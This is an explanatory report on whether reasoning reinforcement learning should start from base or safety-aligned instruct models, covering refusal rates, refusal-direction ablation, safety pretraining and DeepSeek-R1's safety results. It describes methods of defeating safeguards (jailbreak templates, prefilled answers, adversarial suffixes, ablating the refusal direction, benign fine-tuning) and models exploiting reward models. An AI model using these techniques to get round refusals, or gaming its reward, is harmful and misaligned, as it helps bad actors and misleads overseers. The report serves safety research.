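# Starting reasoning reinforcement learning from base models or from safety-aligned instruct models

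## The two starting points and how to compare them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts mathematics and coding problems many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RL starts from an existing model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, which had only learned to predict text. Other developers start from an instruct model, a finished chat model that already follows instructions and refuses most requests for help with harmful tasks such as building a weapon.

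The choice of starting point matters for safety because the RL problems seldom involve harmful requests, so the finished reasoning model's refusals must come mostly from training before or after the RL. Comparing the two starting points therefore means finding out which produces the less harmful reasoning model and how much safety training each needs afterwards.

### From text predictor to chat model

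A base model is a neural network pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, whereas a chat model answers "Paris" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

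In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with written example responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. Lambert estimates that a modern recipe uses around a million of these prompts. Preference training usually follows. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely than the other. In RL from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then uses its scores to train the original model. A model that has gone through these stages is an instruct model.

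Developers generally mix harmful prompts, with suitable responses, into the SFT and preference data rather than train refusals in a separate stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the proportions for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model include about 90,000 prompts from three safety collections, about 4% of the total. Safety data make up about 6% of the 200,000 preference pairs. The roughly 105,000 prompts in the RL stage cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

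In this report, a base model is one without chat or safety training, though it may still have seen text that resembles chat. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instruction data and written reasoning in a late, 100-billion-token phase of the Olmo 3 base model's pretraining. Some authors use "base" more loosely, for whatever checkpoint they start from. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, examines how far pure RL can go on "a large base model", but the starting model is Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a chat model.

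### Where reasoning RL can enter

The table sets out the usual order of training for each start, together with a common hybrid.

| Step | Base start | Hybrid | Instruct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| 2 | Reasoning RL | SFT on written reasoning | SFT on chat responses, refusals included |
| 3 | Chat and safety training, if the model is for public use | Reasoning RL | Preference training |
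| 4 | | Further chat and safety training | Reasoning RL |
| 5 | | | Further safety training, if any |

Researchers call RL that starts from a base model "zero RL" or "RL-Zero". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) defines it as RL on the base model without prior supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and applies it to a range of open base models. Public models trained this way include DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which Ettinger and colleagues released in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix.

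On the instruct side, Mistral built Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning Mistral Small 3 Instruct on reasoning written by its larger model and then running RL. It released the weights. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, took a more direct route in *K2 Think V2* (2026), applying RL to its own K2-V2 Instruct. It published the model, the data and the code.

The hybrid falls between the two starts. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, first had SFT on a few thousand reasoning examples, which developers call a cold start. Olmo 3 Think, the family's main reasoning model, had SFT and DPO before RL, and both stages included the safety prompts counted above. Both models are base-started because their reasoning training began on a base checkpoint, but Olmo 3 Think had already learned to refuse before RL. The timing of the refusal data matters for harmlessness, and the label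 "base-started" doesn't specify it.

### What the reinforcement learning does

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics the program compares the final answer with a reference solution, and for code it runs tests. Most of the studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works in four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. DeepSeek used 16.
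2. The checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, sometimes with a little extra for the right format.
3. The algorithm converts each reward r_i into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from shifting these probabilities.

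Suppose the model writes four answers and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so rare outcomes move the model most. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem, and both Mistral and the Olmo team discard such groups. Ettinger and colleagues skip the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the first example +0.75 and −0.25.

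Nothing in this procedure rewards a refusal. If an instruct model declined a mathematics problem, it would score zero, and the update would make declining less likely. Any direct pressure on refusals therefore discourages them. Any effect on how the model treats harmful requests is a side effect of updates made for other reasons.

Many recipes include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The trainer keeps a copy of an earlier model as a reference and subtracts a penalty as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines the penalty as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the trained model's. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. At ρ = 2, it is 0.31. It is then multiplied by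 a coefficient, β, and Lambert explains that a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the scaled penalty at ρ = 2 would be about 0.0003, compared with advantages of around 1.

The KL penalty may not protect an instruct model's refusals. The trainer computes it on the RL prompts, which are mostly mathematics and code, so it doesn't directly constrain replies to harmful requests. It also pulls the model towards whatever the reference model does, and when training starts from a base model, that reference has had no safety training. In theory, the best policy under the penalty is the reference model's own distribution, reweighted by reward. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which slows drift but doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

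Several developers have dropped the penalty. The Mistral team found that the model moved far from its reference even with the penalty, and judged that the extra copy did not justify the compute it required. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty and saw no instability, and MBZUAI also trained without it. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters. But when they removed the penalty in a test on the smaller model, its reward eventually crashed. They kept a small penalty for the first stage of RL and dropped it later. All of these decisions concerned stable training and reasoning scores, not refusals.

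### Why developers choose one start or the other

The usual argument for starting from a base model is that it can explore more freely. DeepSeek's researchers skipped SFT because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, so a model with more varied output gives RL more to select from. *DeReason* (2026) measured this variety through entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A base model began RL at an entropy of about 2.0, against 0.30 for a model that had undergone SFT. The base model's entropy then fell steeply in the first 20 steps and eventually dropped below the SFT model's.

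Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from finished models on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. On average, the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, while Think kept 38% and Instruct 34%. Some of the RL-Zero models' diversity comes from wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were right on 49–61% of single attempts, compared with 93% for Think. The size of the gap also depends on the models. *Intern-S1* (2025), the report on a scientific multimodal model, compared starting points and found only slightly higher entropy for the base model.

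A base start is also simpler, since the developer can test RL without first assembling a million example responses and a set of preference pairs. However, the resulting model is awkward to use. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, and Tang and colleagues also found poor readability when they scaled up the plain recipe. Small base models may not be usable at all. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) started its Llama experiments from the instruct version because the 3-billion-parameter base model did not follow instructions reliably.

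Instruct starts avoid much of this. Mistral trained Magistral Medium from a chat model using only RL. During that training, the model's score on Mistral's version of IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 86.8 to 87.4, and its score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. *Intern-S1* also reports slightly better final performance from instruct starts, mainly where chat training had already improved a skill such as coding. However, language mixing may depend more on the reward than on the starting model. In Mistral's early runs, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian until the team added a reward for keeping to one language.

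### Retention and end level

Safety results for reasoning models use two easily confused measures, retention and end level. Both are based on the unsafe rate, which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, marks as giving real harmful help. Retention is the change in that rate from the starting checkpoint to the finished model, and end level is the finished model's rate.

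Suppose a base model gives harmful help on 40% of harmful requests both before and after reasoning RL, while the same training raises an instruct model's rate from 5% to 12%. The base model does much better on retention because its rate didn't change, while the instruct model's more than doubled. But the instruct model does better on end level, with a final rate of 12% rather than 40%, so comparing only the changes would favor the more dangerous model.

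MBZUAI's announcement of K2 Think V2 has the reverse gap, reporting the model's safety after RL but not before it. It gives a safety rate of 98.2% for violence, hate, crime and medical harm but no matching figure for K2-V2 Instruct, so readers can't tell whether RL preserved, weakened or improved the refusals. MBZUAI credits the strong results on standard harmful prompts to the SFT that K2-V2 had received earlier, which is plausible but is an inference.

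Neither measure is very informative without a check on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would start with two copies of the same pretrained weights. One copy goes straight into reasoning RL, while the other gets chat and safety training first and then the same RL. Both then receive the same further safety training. The experimenter measures the unsafe rate before the RL, after the RL, and after the further safety training. The first two measurements give retention, and the third shows how far a given amount of safety training lowers each model's unsafe rate.

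The pretrained weights have to match because RL builds heavily on what is already in them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked the word "wait", which reasoning models often write when they recheck their work. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a base-started model built on Qwen2.5-32B, used it 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and its base model never used it in the sample. In MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, whose base model already used the word, RL made it more frequent. If RL builds on harmful habits in the same way as harmless ones, a comparison between a base-started Qwen and an instruct-started Mistral would largely reflect differences in their pretraining.

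The RL data and the number of steps must also match. K2 Think V2 had about 250 steps of RL and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had 2,300, so Olmo had many more steps in which its refusals could weaken. Even with equal steps, the two copies can end up with unequal reasoning skill, and a more skilled model may give more effective help with harmful requests, so the experimenter should record accuracy alongside the unsafe rate.

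Prompt templates, the fixed text that wraps a user's question, are harder to equalize. Under Open-Reasoner-Zero's own template, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 10.8% for the base model to 91.4% after RL, but *Inherited, Not Invented* notes that the base model scores low under that template. Some of the apparent gain therefore comes from the format. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) treats prompt design as a separate variable to test. Safety comparisons are difficult under either kind of template, because a chat template is unfamiliar to many base models, and a plain one takes the instruct model out of the setting in which it learned to refuse. It is therefore sensible to test both models under both templates.

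Harmfulness scores also depend on the judge. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) scored the same models with two automatic judges of harmfulness. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 1.448 with the first, built on the DeBERTa language model, and 0.143 with the second, HarmBench. The judges use different scales, so scores from studies that use different judges can't be compared directly. The choice of harmful prompts matters too, since the same model's HarmBench scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 across five benchmarks. Comparisons should also score the same part of each response. DeepSeek's safety reward model evaluates the reasoning and the answer together, whereas the Olmo team's evaluations remove the reasoning before scoring.

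Researchers can equalize safety training between the two copies in two ways. They can give both copies the same additional safety training after RL to see which start needs less from that point on. Or they can give the base-started copy, after its RL, exactly the safety data that the instruct-started copy received before RL. This shows whether the order matters when the total is the same. A developer with a fixed budget for safety data would care more about the second result.

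Public model families come close to this design but don't meet it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate RL runs from a chat checkpoint and a reasoning checkpoint, but the runs used different mixes of problems. Olmo 3 is the best material for the comparison because every stage is open to inspection, but RL-Zero trained on its own dataset. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that the SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct began from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so the chat model had already been trained to reason before its chat training began.

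## How harmless base models are before any safety training

Several base models refuse a substantial share of direct harmful requests, and at least one refuses nearly all of them, although base models have learned only to predict text. These models therefore have some harmlessness that reasoning RL could reduce. If a base model's unsafe rate were already near its maximum, a model trained from it would do well on retention only because RL could hardly raise that rate further.

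### Refusal rates in base and instruct models

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their instruct versions the 200 harmful requests in the GuidedBench benchmark, without disguising the requests.

| Model | Base refusal rate | Instruct refusal rate | Requests not refused, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | 5 → 0 |
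| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96.0% | 105 → 8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 141 → 29 |

Post-training added 56 percentage points to Ministral's refusal rate and only 2.5 to Qwen's. Qwen's base model refused more often than Ministral's instruct model, so an instruct model from one family is not necessarily safer at the start of reinforcement learning than a base model from another. The appendix that reports these rates does not specify the prompt template or how refusals were counted, and both can change a base model's score considerably.

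In the Alignment Forum post *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench dataset. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

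The same base model can refuse harmful requests at quite different rates in different studies. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also counted refusal phrases at the start of responses, and found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, less than half its rate on GuidedBench. Differences in the requests, the template or the counting rule could each explain the gap.

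A base model may neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it. It may repeat the request or write nonsense, so subtracting its refusal rate from 100% doesn't give its unsafe rate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, measured both refusal and harmful compliance in a small chat model under an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to each request. The model failed to refuse 89.9% of the time, but a judge found harmful compliance in only 21.2% of its responses. The unsafe rates of the LLaMA and Ministral base models could therefore be well below the 52.5% and 70.5% obtained by subtracting their refusal rates from 100%.

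### How the prompt template changes the result

A base model continues the text it receives, so the template largely determines what kind of text follows. Kissane and colleagues had to choose one for each model. The standard chat template worked for Qwen 1.5's base model. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense under its own template, so they changed the labels that mark the two speakers. For LLaMA 1, they used the plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels of its chat version, Vicuna. They left out Vicuna's system prompt, which describes the conversation, so that the base model wouldn't pick up too many cues from it.

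Those cues can greatly change how often a base model refuses. In the comments under the post, a co-author described a further test on Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with plain speaker labels and all of them when Vicuna's system prompt was added. That prompt introduces a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", but doesn't mention refusing. Presumably it makes a polite refusal a more likely continuation than two bare labels do.

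Many of Pythia's responses were what the author called incompetent refusals, in which a model claims that it doesn't understand the request or is unable to help. A model that responded this way to everything would also score 100%, so the score isn't evidence of harmlessness unless we know how often Pythia also refuses harmless requests.

Template effects are a particular problem for measuring retention. If an experimenter tests a base model with bare labels, then tests the finished reasoning model with a system prompt describing a polite assistant, the refusal rate could rise sharply even if RL had no effect on refusals. Both tests therefore need to use the same template.

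### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked for refusal in base models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A refusal direction is a direction in this space along which activations for harmful and harmless requests tend to differ. Researchers can shift activations along it to make a model more or less likely to refuse.

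Du and colleagues measured it in three steps.

1. They ran 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones through the model and recorded the activations.
2. They averaged each group and subtracted, so that r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).
3. They repeated this for every layer and token position and kept the r that worked best for changing refusals.

Two interventions then test whether r affects behavior. Adding r to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the component along r, called ablation, should stop it refusing harmful ones. The formula for ablation is h − r̂(r̂ · h), where h is the activation and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose a toy model has two dimensions, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then r is the difference between them, (2, 0), and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r turns an activation of (2.5, 4) into (4.5, 4), while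 ablation turns it into (0, 4), leaving the second coordinate unchanged because it is perpendicular to r.

Kissane and colleagues added and ablated refusal directions in base models, using directions taken from both the base models and their chat versions. Adding either direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Ablating either one nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models. They concluded that chat training in these two families mostly strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already produced. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction increased refusals but ablation had little effect, so a single direction may not control that model's refusals.

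Du and colleagues ran the transfer the other way, applying the base model's direction to chat models. They used Llama-3.1-8B and two chat models built on it: Meta's Instruct version and an SFT model trained on Tülu 3, a public dataset that includes safety examples. The table gives refusal rates before and after each intervention.

| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful requests, after removing r | Harmless requests, after adding r |
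|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model and had very low cosine similarity with both chat models' directions. By contrast, the SFT model's direction worked fairly well in the Instruct model, although the two models came from separate training runs. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and they report the same pattern for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

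Those are two of the models in which Kissane and colleagues found a shared mechanism. The findings are compatible if r controls refusals mainly when transferred from a chat model to its base model, and not the reverse. The base direction may also be a poor estimate, because removing it from Llama's own base model only lowered refusals from 21% to 17%. It may largely capture the difference in subject matter between harmful and harmless prompts.

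This suggests that reasoning RL could affect refusals differently depending on the starting model. Nearly all of the Instruct model's refusals depend on one direction, so training that weakens it could remove most of them. The Llama base model refuses less often, and Du and colleagues found no single direction that its refusals depend on. Neither study trained its models with RL, so neither tested whether RL weakens these mechanisms.

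### Where the refusals come from

ChatGPT transcripts are one likely source of base models' refusals. They have spread across the web since the chatbot's release in November 2022, and they contain many refusals. The Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models, both trained after that date, often refused in the style of a chat model. All of LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests, with short, blunt statements where Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Pythia's training data also predates ChatGPT. Transcripts therefore can't be the only source of refusals, though they may explain why newer base models refuse so much like chat models. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which could account for some of the difference.

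Base models may also learn to refuse from instruction data in pretraining. A commenter on the post pointed out that, according to Qwen2's technical report, its developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data and also mixed in instruction data. If those earlier models had learned to refuse, the new base model could have learned to refuse from the text they wrote. The Olmo 3 team also added instruction data late in pretraining. A developer who starts RL from a recent base model may therefore inherit some safety training from an older chat model.

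Peng and colleagues suggest that data filtering and safety examples in pretraining could explain the refusals they observed in all three base models, but they did not test this. Qwen3.5's 97.5% figure could also reflect ordinary instruction data. To determine the cause, researchers would have to compare models pretrained with and without each of these three factors.

### Safety built into pretraining

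Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for deliberate safety work. The most common form is filtering, which removes harmful documents from the training data. To test its limits, they trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on synthetic data about invented drugs and their outcomes. The filtered data still described harmful side effects, which patients may need to know about, but left out text that started from a harmful outcome and named a drug that would cause it.

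After chat training, the model refused direct requests for such drugs, but it named a correct one 30.6% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer. It had evidently learned to reverse the facts in the harmless text. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Safety reflection pretraining keeps the training text and adds safety judgments to it. A program splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe, and the label goes directly after the passage. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop after producing something harmful.

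Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without safety labels. They tested the base models on JB-Completions, which recasts harmful requests as passages to continue and so suits models that have never been trained on chats. Attacks succeeded on 9.89% of prompts for the ordinary base model and 2.92% for the one trained with safety labels. A variant that also included short hints connecting each passage to the next lowered the rate to 1.01%.

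These reductions of about 70% and 90% came entirely from pretraining. But the ordinary model's 9.89% was already low. Its training text had passed through quality and safety filters, and a model this small often produces incoherent answers that a judge wouldn't count as harmful help. The benefit for a large, capable base model could therefore be bigger or smaller.

The benefit also depended on the chat training that followed. Li and colleagues trained models with different combinations of pretraining and chat training, then had each one continue a harmful answer from its first 20 characters.

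| Safety labels in pretraining | Safety labels in chat training | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

The pretraining labels gave no protection after ordinary chat training, even though the chat data included standard safety examples. They helped only when chat training continued the labeling. A base model's measured harmlessness may therefore disappear in later training that doesn't reinforce it, and reasoning RL on mathematics and code does little of that.

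### Why refusing direct requests does not show robustness

The base-model refusal rates above all come from direct requests, which Li and colleagues rank as the easiest kind of test. In harder tests, the attacker manipulates the prompt or the start of the answer, and in the hardest, the attacker can fine-tune the model. Their ordinary chat model almost never complied with direct requests, but it complied 64.2% of the time when given the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The instruct version of Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model, refused every direct request in GuidedBench, but Peng and colleagues found that an automated attack spread over several turns succeeded on 70.5% of them.

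There is little reason to expect base models to do better under attack. A model trained only to continue text is especially likely to comply when an attacker supplies the start of an answer. Even Qwen3.5's base model, with its 97.5% refusal rate, could still give harmful help when the prompt is not a plain question.

Fine-tuning is the closest of these tests to reasoning training, and it can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. Li and colleagues took their best model, which was trained with safety labels in both stages and had appeared to refuse every direct harmful request, and fine-tuned it on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It still complied with no harmful requests when they mixed in about 30 examples from its earlier chat training and used a template that prompted a safety judgment at the start of each answer. Without either precaution, it complied with 20.75%. This was supervised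 training on written solutions, and RL changes a model differently, so the figure doesn't predict the effect of reasoning RL.

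## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: reinforcement learning from a base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model to start reasoning RL with no chat or safety training. Measuring its refusals would directly show how that RL affects the harmlessness a base model already has, but DeepSeek reports no safety results for it. DeepSeek reports safety results only for the finished R1, which had safety training in its last stage. On most tests, R1 still gives harmful help more often than DeepSeek-V3, a chat model DeepSeek built on the same base.

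### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers probably include refusals, so V3-Base may have learned to refuse from chatbot text, as the newer Qwen and Gemma base models may have done.

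The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model at this stage because it had found that the trained model may learn to exploit one in long runs. Its reasoning RL data consist of about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Nearly half of the science questions are on chemistry and 31% on biology.

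Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its instruction following appears to have declined. On IFEval, V3-Base scored 58.6 and R1-Zero 46.6, while the chat model V3 scored 86.1. A long run of RL may therefore have weakened a behavior that was not part of the reward. Refusals were not part of the reward either, but they may not have changed in the same way. The IFEval comparison is also rough, because a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt.

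The same problem would affect a safety test. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. That description alone could increase refusals, as Vicuna's system prompt did for Pythia, so a fair test of what R1-Zero retained from V3-Base would have to prompt both models with that template.

### What the moving reference model does

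DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so V3-Base was the reference for only about 4% of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. After that, the KL penalty penalized R1-Zero for moving away from its own recent behavior rather than from V3-Base's.

DeepSeek explains why it updates the reference model during training in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Over thousands of steps, the model being trained can move far from its first reference, and updating the reference gives it room to explore while keeping training stable.

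Small changes can add up under this arrangement. Suppose the probability of some answer falls by 10% in each 400-step window. Within a window, the probability ratio ρ in the KL penalty reaches at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the penalty reaches only 0.006. But over the run's 26 windows, the answer's probability falls to 0.9²⁶, or about 6.5%, of its original value. If V3-Base had remained the reference, ρ would have reached 15.5 and the penalty 11.7, about 2,000 times as much.

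Even that larger penalty would have been weak, because multiplying it by DeepSeek's KL coefficient of 0.001 gives about 0.012, compared with advantages of around 1. Under DeepSeek's settings, R1-Zero could have drifted freely with or without the replacement.

Replacing the reference model after 400 steps does little harm when training starts from V3-Base, which had no safety training to preserve. The same recipe would do more harm to an instruct model, because after 400 steps no term in the training objective would refer to the original checkpoint, which had learned to refuse harmful requests.

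### From V3-Base to R1

R1 is a separate model from R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it in four stages and named the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Checkpoint | Starting weights | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on reasoning problems | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of cold-start examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 |
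| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning problems, then on general data as well | 79.8 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek scored these checkpoints on 21 benchmarks, none of which measures compliance with harmful requests. Its safety tables cover only two of its own models, V3 and the finished R1. They give no safety score for V3-Base, R1-Zero or any Dev checkpoint, so there is no starting score from which to calculate retention.

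To create the cold-start data, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. Human annotators supplied example rewrites for V3 to follow and checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for product reasons, since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud. V3's safety training could have influenced the rewritten solutions, but a model has little reason to refuse when the problems are in mathematics and coding.

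In the first RL stage, DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero method and added a reward for keeping to one language. Instruction following barely changed, and the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Reasoning RL therefore did little damage to general behavior when it followed even a small amount of SFT.

**SFT on reasoning and general data.** Dev2 generated solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 other examples, such as creative writing, factual questions and translation, reusing part of V3's SFT data. It then restarted from V3-Base and trained it on the combined set. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) also point out this restart in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*.

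DeepSeek discarded the weights from the first two stages when it restarted from the base model. If the first RL stage weakened Dev2's refusals, that weakness could reach R1 only through the text that Dev2 wrote, nearly all of it about mathematics and code. R1 started from a base model, but its released weights went through SFT before any RL, so R1 is weak evidence about the effects of RL without prior SFT.

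This stage may also have given R1 its first refusals. DeepSeek reused SFT data from V3, a finished chat model, and that data probably included refusals. DeepSeek doesn't say how many of them it reused. Its breakdown of the 804,745 examples covers mathematics, code, science, logic and general data, but has no separate count for safety like the one the Olmo 3 team published.

R1's second RL stage, the last in its training, ran for 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the rewards came only from rules, as in R1-Zero. DeepSeek added general data and preference rewards in the last 400 steps. The data included 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. DeepSeek kept this part short because a model can learn to exploit a reward model. In one of its runs, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

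R1's RL included only a small amount of safety training. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step. If it did the same here, R1 saw at most 12,800 questions of all kinds in those 400 steps, and many of the 12,000 harmlessness questions were probably never used. The timing of this training may have helped, though, because no reasoning RL followed that could weaken what R1 had learned.

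### The safety reward model

To reward harmlessness, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and labelled each response safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. It then trained a reward model to predict these labels and used the model's scores as the reward for R1's responses to harmful questions during RL. This was the only part of R1's RL that could reward declining a harmful request.

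The helpfulness reward model was trained on pairs of responses to predict which was better. Labeling each response separately is more suitable for safety, because the better of two harmful responses may still be harmful.

DeepSeek also had the two reward models score different parts of the response. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well, because harmful content can appear there even when the answer is harmless. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asked R1 how to break into the United Nations' networks. In its reasoning, R1 went through phishing and attacks on outside suppliers, then noted that this was illegal and refused. A reward model that scored only the refusal would have rated the response as safe, even though users can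 see R1's reasoning.

The training did not close this gap. DeepSeek rated 58.0% of R1's responses to HarmBench's harmful requests safe with the reasoning hidden and 35.0% with it included. Zhou and colleagues also found the reasoning less safe than the answers. On a test of misuse of code-running tools, 49.6% of R1's answers were safe, compared with 38.9% of its reasoning. Comparisons with other models therefore depend on whether the test covers reasoning, because R1 looks safer when only its answers are scored.

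### DeepSeek's own safety results

DeepSeek's main safety test has 1,120 questions in four areas: discrimination, illegal activity, harm to people, and ethics. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subcategories and translated them into English. GPT-4o sorted the responses into three groups. A safe response engages with the question and warns about the risks, a rejection simply declines, and an unsafe response breaks the guidelines. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on more than 95% of a sample.

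DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. It tested both models with and without the external filter it runs on its own service.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Rejected, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
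| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On direct questions, R1's unsafe rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than V3's, with most of the gap coming from two areas. R1 was unsafe on 28.9% of questions about illegal activity, compared with 17.3% for V3, and on 32.5% of questions about harm to people, compared with 17.5%. The two models had similar unsafe rates on questions about discrimination. Jailbreaks had a far larger effect, roughly doubling V3's unsafe rate and more than tripling R1's.

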